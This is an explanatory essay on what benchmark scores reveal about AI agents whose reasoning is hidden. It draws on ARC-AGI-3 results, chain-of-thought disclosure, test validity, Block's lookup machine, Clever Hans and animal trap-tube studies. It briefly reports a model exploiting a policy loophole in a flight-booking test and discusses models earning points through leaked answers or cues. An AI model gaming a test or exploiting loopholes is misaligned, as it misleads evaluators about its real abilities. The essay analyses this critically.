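# Can benchmark scores show how well an AI agent solves problems when its reasoning is hidden?

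## The question and the terms it needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and readers take the scores as a measure of what the model can do. Most early benchmarks had a model answer questions and checked the answers. Many newer ones test agents, which are models that act in steps and choose each action after seeing the result of the last. An agent can take hundreds of steps to solve a task, and the people who score it often see the steps but not the reasoning that led to them.

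One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra played ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that each show the player a grid of coloured cells and offer a few controls, without explaining what the controls do or what counts as winning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another, so in the second it won practically every game. The testers could watch each move and read some shorthand notes that Astra kept, such as one giving the turn number, the player's coordinates and the direction it faced. But in the set-up with the higher score, Astra's reasoning passed from move to move in what ARC Prize calls an "opaque reasoning state", and the foundation never saw its contents.

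Astra won, but the people who ran the test cannot say how it worked out the games. What can they infer from its 99.9% score about its ability to solve problems? The answer depends partly on what "reasoning" is in such a system and on where that reasoning leaves a written record.

### Tokens, forward passes and the chain of thought

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who has written a long explainer on Astra, describes the steps. Software splits the text into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers (22 in one small recent model), and each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on the other tokens. After the last layer, the model produces one new token. This single run through the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to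 its input and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The arrangement has a built-in limit. Within a forward pass, results travel only from lower layers to higher ones, so a calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers supply will not fit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to measure this limit by calculating a ceiling for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's openly available models. They counted the elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that have to happen one after another between one token and the next. There are at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* of these, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the ceiling, because nearly all the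 extra work happens in parallel. A single step of reasoning in the everyday sense presumably takes a great many of these operations, so the ceiling allows far fewer than 11,662 such steps.

A model can get round the limit by producing a chain of thought, which is text it writes for itself while working towards an answer or action. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, includes an example that finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. Each division after the first needs the remainder from the one before. Once a remainder is in the text, the next forward pass can take it as input at the first layer. In a standard language model, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only by being written out in this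 way.

Developers now explicitly train "reasoning models" to reason at length in a chain of thought before they act or answer (Korbak et al., *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). A setting usually called reasoning effort controls how much the model writes first.

Even so, some of the work never becomes text. Every token comes out of a forward pass, and any intermediate work in the network's internal states is hidden reasoning. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Astra runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token, so the hidden share may be larger than in earlier models. Raschka stresses that Astra still writes chains of thought too. Some of the opaque state that ARC Prize could not see may therefore be withheld reasoning, which is ordinary text that OpenAI has chosen not to release. Disclosure by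 OpenAI would not turn the hidden reasoning into text.

### Agents and their harnesses

A model by itself only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In a puzzle game, the harness sends the model the current grid as text. The model replies with a move, and the harness makes the move and sends back the new grid. An agent that operates a computer works the same way, but with screenshots instead of grids and mouse clicks instead of moves.

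The harness's control over memory can decide the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games under the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the same model scored roughly three times as high on the public games.

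OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize has since decided to publish results from both kinds of harness because they measure different things. One compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and the other shows how a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together", so a score for Astra always describes Astra in a particular harness.

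### Three senses of "non-verbal"

People may call a problem-solver non-verbal because the task contains no language, because the solver writes nothing while it works, or because it writes something outsiders cannot read. These are separate properties that require different evidence.

ARC-AGI-3 is an example of a task without language. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) rules out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The foundation also keeps the games' informal names from the public, since a name might give away the goal. However, the model still receives a short English prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should win, and it receives the grids as text because text is what it reads.

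GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller OpenAI model, is an example of a solver that answers without writing a chain of thought when its reasoning effort is set to "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists Terra among the models that accept this setting. GPT-6 Astra does not accept it, although ARC Prize's results include an Astra run labeled "none", so customers cannot repeat that run with the released model. Even with reasoning switched off, a model in an agent test can still write notes to itself in its reply, and ARC Prize's standard prompt states that the entire reply will carry over to the next turn.

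Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's current top public model, and outsiders cannot read the reasoning it writes while solving a problem. If a customer asks for a greatest common divisor, the model may write out its working, but the customer does not receive the original text.

The properties combine in several ways:

| Solver and task | Task without language | Writes nothing while working | Outsiders cannot read its reasoning text |
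|---|---|---|---|
| The Duck, playing ARC-AGI-3 | yes | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra at effort "none", answering a question in English | no | yes | no such text |
| Claude Fable 5.2, answering a question in English | no | no | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra with reasoning on, playing ARC-AGI-3 | yes | no | yes |
| A program pressing buttons at random, playing ARC-AGI-3 | yes | yes | no such text |

The Duck, an entry by the company Tufa Labs, won a prize from ARC Prize in the summer of 2026. It is a small open-source language model that plays the wordless games by writing and running Python programs, so a solver can produce a lot of text while working on an entirely non-verbal task. The random program is included as a warning that a silent agent can sometimes succeed without doing any reasoning, hidden or otherwise. ARC-AGI-3's designers calculate that it wins the first level of one game once in 355 attempts.

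### What developers show

The developer decides whether outsiders can read a model's chain of thought. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking text, whereas Claude 4 models return a summary. Recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the original. The three neat divisions of 1071 and 462 are one of these summaries, so the text Claude wrote may have looked rather different. Anthropic also sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software passes back so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

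OpenAI's practice is similar. According to its guide *Reasoning models*, from the time of GPT-5.5, customers can get a count of the reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary, but not the tokens themselves. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced were reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only the 162 that were not reasoning.

Both companies give brief safety reasons. Anthropic mentions preventing misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* has only the phrase "for safety". Kahn also points out a commercial benefit, since competitors find it harder to train a cheaper model on reasoning they cannot copy.

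Withholding the reasoning matters less when readers can check the result itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced two new theorems about the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI released only an "abridged chain of thought", but it also released the proofs. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it, whereas a game score gives a reader nothing comparable to check.

Models with open weights, whose trained networks anyone can download, are the main exception. DeepSeek V4 returns its chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer. In an example from DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, an agent asked about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou first fetches today's date. It then writes in its chain of thought that today is 19 April, so tomorrow is 20 April, and that it will now call the weather function. Anyone who runs the larger version, V4 Pro, on their own machines can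 also choose a mode without a chain of thought, according to vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. OpenAI also has an open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host the model to return the raw text by default, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

### Four questions in one

"Does the score show that the agent can solve problems?" runs together four questions.

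1. Did the system solve these tasks?
2. Will it solve new tasks of the same kind?
3. By what process did it solve them?
4. Will it succeed outside the test?

A score comes closest to answering the question for these tasks, but only if the scoring rule is sound. Anthropic reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight under an airline's policy, it found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the benchmark marked it as a failure.

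ARC Prize has built a program that shows how much the other questions differ. It scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying moves that human players made earlier. Judged by score alone, it is a perfect player, but it has nothing to replay in a game without a recording. Anyone who knows the process can predict this failure without running a new test, which is the main reason to care about process. A sceptic might answer that we don't need to know the process, because testing the system on enough new games would expose the trick anyway. That is a fair reply for new games of the same kind. It works less well for success outside the test, because nobody can try a system on everything it will meet there. ARC Prize itself cautions that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

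Here, a score "alone" means the number plus knowledge of the tasks, the scoring rule and the harness, because the number means nothing without them. A well-designed scoring rule can make the number more informative. The ARC-AGI-3 score, for instance, depends on how many moves the agent needed compared with people, which a simple count of wins would not show.

"Alone" then excludes four other kinds of evidence, which different people can provide. Testers can publish logs, the records of what the agent did at each step. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out where two models that had both scored below 1% went wrong. Anyone with access to a model can run controls, which repeat a test with one thing changed, as OpenAI did when it altered the harness around Sol. The developer decides whether to release the reasoning text,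 if the model writes any. Inspecting the network itself requires the weights, and the developers of Astra and Fable 5.2 control access to theirs.

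## What a test score can establish in principle

Suppose an agent wins 90% of a set of puzzle games, and someone concludes that it can solve problems of that kind. The score describes what happened on particular tasks in a particular harness. The conclusion describes the agent, and reaching it takes extra assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that the measurement supports the inference only when combined with the assumptions. A claim about problem-solving needs roughly four of them:

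1. Solving the tasks in the intended way takes the ability.
2. Nothing else earns the points.
3. The tasks represent the wider class of problems that the claim is about.
4. The test conditions let the agent show what it can do.

A low score is a sign of inability only if the test conditions were good enough for the agent to show its ability. This assumption matters much less when a high score is read as a sign of ability, because an agent that passes must have had good enough conditions to pass.

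Each assumption can hold to some degree. When the evidence for one is weak, Freiesleben and Zezulka advise narrowing the claim and rechecking it. For example, the claim that an agent wins grid puzzles made by a particular designer needs much less support than the claim that it solves problems.

### Do the tasks take the ability?

Psychologists have worried about this for longer than computer scientists have, because nobody can observe a person's reasoning ability directly and compare it with a test result. Construct validity is their term for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In the classic account, from 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that an ability gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other abilities and to things people can observe.

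*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) uses reasoning as an example. In a widely used theory of human abilities, reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence or working through a syllogism. People who reason well also tend to do well on tests of other abilities, such as working memory. We have reason to trust a new reasoning test if its scores fit this pattern. If the people who score highest on it do no better than anyone else at syllogisms, then either the test measures something else or the theory is wrong. One benchmark can't show which, however good its questions are.

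Accounts of test validity vary in strictness. Denny Borsboom argued in 2004 that a test is valid only if the ability it measures exists and differences in that ability cause differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked instead whether the evidence justifies a given interpretation or use of the score. To meet Borsboom's standard, researchers would have to find something inside the network that corresponds to reasoning, and so far they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane's approach does little to define "reasoning". Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models.

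The network approach has a practical advantage for a system that outsiders can't inspect, since a tester needs only more tests. Freiesleben notes that running many tests on one model is also far easier than running them all on the same group of people. However, the network comes from human psychology. Someone who can solve a hard logic puzzle can nearly always solve an easy one, but a model's abilities may not be related in the same way, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may be linked to different abilities in a model than in a person. Researchers can estimate from data which abilities go together, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does with a statistical model of many benchmark results.

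Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark developers deal with any of this. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the oldest from 2018, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out the irrelevant ones, which left 522. Then 29 specialists reviewed those by hand, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

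Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a higher score reflected a better model or chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

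These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it does not cover the newest agent tests.

A benchmark can be good evidence for a modest claim but poor evidence for a broader one. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, as their worked example. Its creators describe it as a way to probe informal reasoning, and say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model misread the story, reasoned badly or made an arithmetic mistake, and the score does not distinguish between these errors. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a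 test of grade-school maths, but they want more clarity from anyone who uses it to measure "logical reasoning".

### Other ways to earn the points

An agent may score points on a task without using the ability that the intended solution requires. It may have seen the answers in training, exploited a flaw in the scoring rule or guessed correctly. Models do significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, and Bean and colleagues read this as a likely sign of contamination.

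How much this damages a score depends on how often systems without the ability pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the damage:

P(able | pass) = P(pass | able) × P(able) ÷ [P(pass | able) × P(able) + P(pass | unable) × P(unable)]

Suppose 100 of 200 systems have the ability, so a system chosen at random has a 50% probability of having it. If 90 of the able systems and 10 of the others pass the test, 90 of the 100 passes come from able systems, and a pass raises the probability to 90%. If the answers have leaked and 80 of the others pass, 90 of the 170 passes come from able systems. A pass then raises the probability only to about 53%, even though the able systems did equally well in both cases.

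| Share of unable systems that pass | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |

With the leaky test, a fail is much more informative than a pass. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because it would take 19 independent passes on the leaky test to match one pass on the strict one. If a system has memorised the answers, it will pass every time, so its passes aren't independent and the later ones add no evidence.

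A tester can estimate how often systems that can't solve the problems still pass by running some of those systems. One is the random button-presser, whose rare wins show that luck explains very little of a high score. Another is ARC Prize's replay program, which wins every public game. A perfect score on those games is therefore weak evidence of problem-solving ability in any system that might have learned the winning moves from a recording. These estimates cover only the shortcuts the tester has thought of. Readable reasoning may reveal a shortcut that nobody anticipated, but when the reasoning is hidden, the tester has to guess which shortcuts to test for.

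### A machine that looks everything up

The most extreme shortcut would be a machine that stored a good response to everything. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He used it to argue against a view that people had drawn from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On this view, a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type.

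Block imagines a large, clever, well-funded team that lists every conversation people could type in an hour in which one side's replies make sense. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge's next message, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, yet Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He credits any clever pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

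Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. His argument excludes some processes, such as bare look-up, but leaves many others open. He thinks Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles from ours.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block's own rough estimate is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test such a machine could survive. English carries about 5 bits of information per word, and people speak about 200 words a minute, which comes to 16.7 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of conversations that the machine has to store, so each extra second multiplies it by about 100,000. Leaving aside the time that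 signals take to cross the store, the longest test the machine can pass is

*t* = log₂(*αr*³) ÷ *β*

where *r* is the radius of the store, *α* is how densely it packs information and *β* is the 16.7 bits a second. Because of the logarithm, enormous increases in storage buy almost no time. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every 10⁻¹⁰⁵ cubic metres or so, would last about 37 seconds, and making the universe ten times wider would add 0.6 seconds. Signals also need time to travel across the store, which brings the limit down to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six.

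Block had already answered this kind of objection. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and an imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition, just as a definition of life is wrong if it would count paper clips as alive. Shieber's numbers are compatible with that argument because they concern what passing a test is evidence for. They show that in our universe, a machine that passes a long, open-ended test couldn't be a look-up table.

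Shieber's calculation is much less reassuring about benchmarks. The table for a conversation has to be huge because the judge can type anything, but for a game that always responds the same way to the same moves, it needs only one entry, a recorded win. ARC Prize's replay program is a Block machine for the public games, and it fits easily on an ordinary computer.

In practice, new tasks rule out the table, because an agent that wins games nobody had seen or recorded before the test can't be replaying stored wins. But the agent could still be something between a table and a good reasoner. Block points out that people in a long Turing test get bored and lose track, so an imitation needn't be perfect. A "hybrid" with a modest store of conversations and some tricks might do as well as most people. He has in mind the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by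 picking out key words such as "father" and returning a stock reply. An agent with a large stock of common game patterns and a few rules for combining them could win many new games, and would fail at those its patterns didn't cover. One could also argue that a large enough stock, combined flexibly enough, is problem-solving ability. Block doesn't say how to distinguish such a stock from problem-solving ability, and admits he can't say much about what the necessary "richness" of processing consists in.

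A score combines four questions, and Block's argument is about the one concerning process. Block stipulates that his imaginary machine can handle every conversation of an hour or less, so it succeeds on the tasks it has already been given and on new ones of the same kind. It would be good enough for someone who only wanted sensible replies for an hour, though any real lookup table would have gaps.

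### From these tasks to new ones

Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for a score to generalize to unseen tasks of the same kind. The test tasks must be independent of the model, which implies that its developer didn't train on them. They must also be independent random draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them.

It is easy to underestimate how many tasks a test needs. An agent that wins all of 25 randomly drawn games may still lose one game in nine on average, since such an agent would win 25 in a row about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, an agent that wins 100 out of 100 may still have a failure rate of about 3%.

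Random drawing is harder to arrange, because nobody has a list of all possible puzzle games to draw from. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used any random sampling. In the same review, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their tasks from whatever data was readily available, and another 27.0% took some of their tasks that way. Choosing tasks by availability can bias a score even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do on similar problems with awkward numbers.

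Claims about success outside the test need still more evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model sorts images into fixed categories. Good statistics can show that a model will do well on more images from the same source, but not that it will do well on other image-sorting problems or is good at "image classification" in general. Each of these broader claims needs its own evidence, such as results on the other problems.

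It also matters what "new" means for a particular system, since a puzzle that is new to one may be routine for another that has practised thousands like it. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, built a definition of intelligence on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet separates skill, which is how well a system does at a task, from the efficiency with which it acquires skill. Developers can buy skill at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, so skill alone reveals little about how a system will cope with something unfamiliar. Intelligence, for Chollet, is the efficiency. Stripped of its weightings, the formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

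generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far a task goes beyond what the system needed to do well in training. If two agents win the same game, one after playing ten similar games and the other after ten million, they have equal skill, but the first has generalised much further from much less experience.

The definition is clear but hard to apply to commercial models, because developers rarely disclose enough about the training data for testers to tell how much relevant experience a model had. Testers can avoid this problem by creating tasks that are new to every agent and measuring how quickly each one learns them, but this works only if the tasks really are new. A customer who needs tax returns filled in may also reasonably not care whether the system learned the job from ten examples or ten million, and learning efficiency matters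 to them only when the tax rules change.

### Whether the agent could show what it can do

Low scores raise a different problem, because a system can fail at a task it is able to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", and they lose track of long sentences with several nested clauses. They make these mistakes because their memory and attention are limited, even though they know the grammar.

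Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should take the same care as psychologists who study infants. Babies seem to expect objects to fall. When researchers show them a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, so this isn't evidence that they know nothing about gravity.

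Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. In one experiment, Zhou and Firestone used images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that image-recognition networks had confidently labelled as familiar objects. One pattern of bars and swirls was labelled "crossword puzzle". The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "none of these". When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, so some of the networks' bizarre errors came from the limited choice of answers.

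Better test conditions don't always raise a machine's score. In another study that Firestone describes, Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple visual relations. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. People find this trivial when given the same two answers to choose from. Firestone couldn't find an unfair condition that explained the failure, and took it as a sign of a real gap in the networks of the time. A low score becomes evidence of inability once testers have corrected for other plausible causes and the agent still fails.

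The memory settings that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 are a performance limit of this sort, so its low score in the official harness did not show that it couldn't solve the games. But the idea of competence needs some restrictions, or a developer could blame every failure on the test conditions.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed a definition of ability under which a model can do a task if, in some conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as aimed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", without suggesting that the model has intentions. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests may therefore keep the ability but try less often.

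Under their behavioural check for trying, the output should change when the task changes in a way that matters and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when the user changes 23 to 24, and still answer 57 when the user writes "plus" instead of the sign. A model that has been told to always output 57 will wrongly give the same answer after the first change. The check doesn't require reading any reasoning, so it also works on a game-playing agent that shows none. If a tester moves a wall, an agent that is solving the puzzle should take a different route, whereas the replay program will walk into the wall.

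The definition also affects how to compare models. Harding and Sharadin would let each model work in the conditions that suit it best, as long as those conditions don't give it the answer. Testers often use identical conditions for fairness, but these may hold one model back more than another. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, if the harness only preserved GPT-6 Astra's own work, the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is the better guide to what it can do, and the 62.7% doesn't count against it. A company that plans to run Astra in a harness with little memory should still consider the lower score, because Harding and Sharadin also allow for abilities that a system has only in a particular setting.

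A check of this kind cannot distinguish between two processes that would give the same output under every change a tester could make. Harding and Sharadin accept this and suggest that deciding what best explains a model's output may sometimes require looking inside the network.

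## How problem-solving is judged in animals that cannot explain themselves

A crow that gets food out of a tube can't explain how it did so, and several different processes could produce the same success. Psychologists therefore change the task and watch whether the animal's behaviour changes in the right way, much as Harding and Sharadin propose to do with language models. For more than a century, researchers have been careful about inferring how an animal solved a problem, partly because of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from people watching him.

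### Clever Hans

In 1904, a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. Hans also appeared to spell, recognise musical notes and give the day of the week for any date. A group of experts looked for the usual tricks of animal trainers and found none.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that when he held up number cards only the horse could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or bad temper could not explain the failures.

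Hans was evidently getting the answers from the people around him. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, and Hans was right in only two of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner. With the blinders still on but the questioner in view, Hans was right 89% of the time, so discomfort from the blinders didn't explain the failures. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the cue. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other questioners made the same movements without knowing it. Once Pfungst knew the signals, he could make Hans tap any number he chose.

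Some of the controls didn't fully block cues from people. Hans got 4 of 14 dates right in a test where the questioner didn't know the answers, but his keeper, who did, was standing nearby. With an earlier, smaller set of blinders, observers often couldn't tell whether Hans was peeping over the edge, and he was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight, which made it look as though Hans didn't need to see anyone.

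Hans's high score predicted how well he would do in front of a questioner who knew the answer, but it was misleading about his method and therefore about how he would do when the questioner didn't know. Benchmarks can contain similar cues. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features predict the answers to questions in language model benchmarks, so a model might use those features instead of solving the problem.

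### The trap-tube

Pfungst could remove Hans's cue without changing the arithmetic. This is harder when the cue is part of the problem, as in the trap-tube task, a standard test of whether animals understand physical causes.

A clear horizontal tube contains a piece of food. A hole in the floor of the tube opens into a closed pocket, the trap. The animal uses a stick to move the food towards one end. In one direction the food comes out and the animal can eat it, and in the other it drops into the trap. An animal that chose an end at random would succeed about half the time, as would one that always chose the same end if the experimenter varied the trap's position.

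Doing better than that shows that the animal has learned something, but it could be any of several things. It might have learned to put the stick in at the end farther from the food, to move food away from the trap, or to keep food away from gaps in the floor. It might also understand that unsupported food falls. All four would produce a perfect score on the original task, so researchers devised versions in which they come apart:

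| Version of the task | Uses the end farther from the food | Moves food away from the trap | Avoids gaps in the floor | Understands that food falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap in the middle, food to one side | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Food in the middle, trap to one side | guesses | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Trap upside down and harmless | still uses the far end | still avoids the trap | can ignore the trap | can ignore the trap |
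| Two holes, only one with a base to catch the food | guesses | guesses | guesses | chooses the hole without a base |

*Tubes, tables and traps* (Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares, 2008) reviews the early results from the trap-tube task. Of the first four capuchin monkeys tested, only one had solved it after 120 trials. When the experimenters turned the trap upside down so that it could no longer catch the food, she kept using the end farther from the food, so they concluded that she had learned a rule about distance. Other researchers then put the food in the middle, where that rule is useless, and two of five chimpanzees still solved the task. They could have been moving food away from the trap without knowing why. In a repeat of the study, the one chimpanzee that learned the task kept avoiding the trap when it was upside down.

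That last result is weaker than it looks, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. Even an animal that understood the trap might keep avoiding it out of habit. Accounts differ on what people do. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* lists as one problem with the trap-tube that adult humans fail critical controls, whereas Martin-Ordas and colleagues describe a study in which adults did not avoid the harmless trap.

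New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, did better. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, reports that three of six crows learned the original task. The three still succeeded when experimenters removed irrelevant features, such as a blue rim around the hole, and they passed the upside-down trap test. They also solved the trap-table, which poses the same problem with apparatus that looks very different. But they failed when the tube had two holes and only one had a base. Taylor concludes that the crows understood something about visible holes and surfaces, but finds no evidence that they understood gravity.

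The successful monkey, chimpanzees and crows would all count as having solved the problem if they had been tested only on the original tube. Their results on the variations suggest that they solved it in different ways, and can be used to predict where each would go wrong next. More trials on the original tube would not have revealed this.

Martin-Ordas and colleagues gave 20 great apes at Leipzig Zoo two versions of one problem, a tube with a trap and an open platform with a trap. Nearly all the apes had 36 trials on each. Five apes solved both tasks, seven solved only the platform, three solved only the tube and five solved neither. If success on one task were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect about 4.8 apes to solve both, which is almost exactly what happened. The correlation between the two scores was 0.13. Construct validity depends on this sort of evidence, which here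 counts against the idea that both tasks measured one general understanding of traps. With only 20 apes, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5.

An ape that fails may also understand more than its score suggests. In one version of the trap-table task, apes choose between two rakes that are already in position, one of which will pull food into a hole. *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task* (2008) confirmed that they do no better than chance. When they could choose where to insert a single tool, around 80% solved the task on the first trial. The trap was the same in both versions, so the apes failed the first because of how they had to give their answer.

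### Morgan's canon

Many psychologists follow Morgan's canon, named after the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Under this rule, an observer should not explain an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one is enough to explain it. The lower explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal learns to connect a cue with a reward or repeats whatever worked before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes several objections to Morgan's canon. With enough ingenuity, people can invent an associative explanation for almost any result after the fact. If researchers always prefer these explanations, associative learning will seem more common than it is, and they will then have another reason to prefer them. Following the canon keeps researchers from crediting animals with abilities they lack, but it also leads them to miss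 some that the animals have.

It is also often unclear which explanation is the lower one. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what AI researchers can learn from animal studies, describes chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture matching one they had just seen. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about particular pictures. Learning 17 such rules requires less abstraction than grasping a general idea of sameness, but one general rule is surely the simpler explanation of the score.

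Some philosophers defend a version of Morgan's canon that has little to do with simplicity. They read Morgan as saying that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and so should be rarer in nature. That is a reasonable starting assumption about a crow. In either version, the canon is more useful as a reason to run another experiment than as a way to settle an argument without one. Researchers found the limits of what the crows had learned by testing them with the two-hole tube, not by applying a general preference for modest explanations.

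### Reading the errors

Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) argue in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* that researchers pay too much attention to whether animals succeed. Different processes can lead to the same success but tend to go wrong in different ways, so signature testing looks for the pattern of errors, limits and biases that a particular process should produce.

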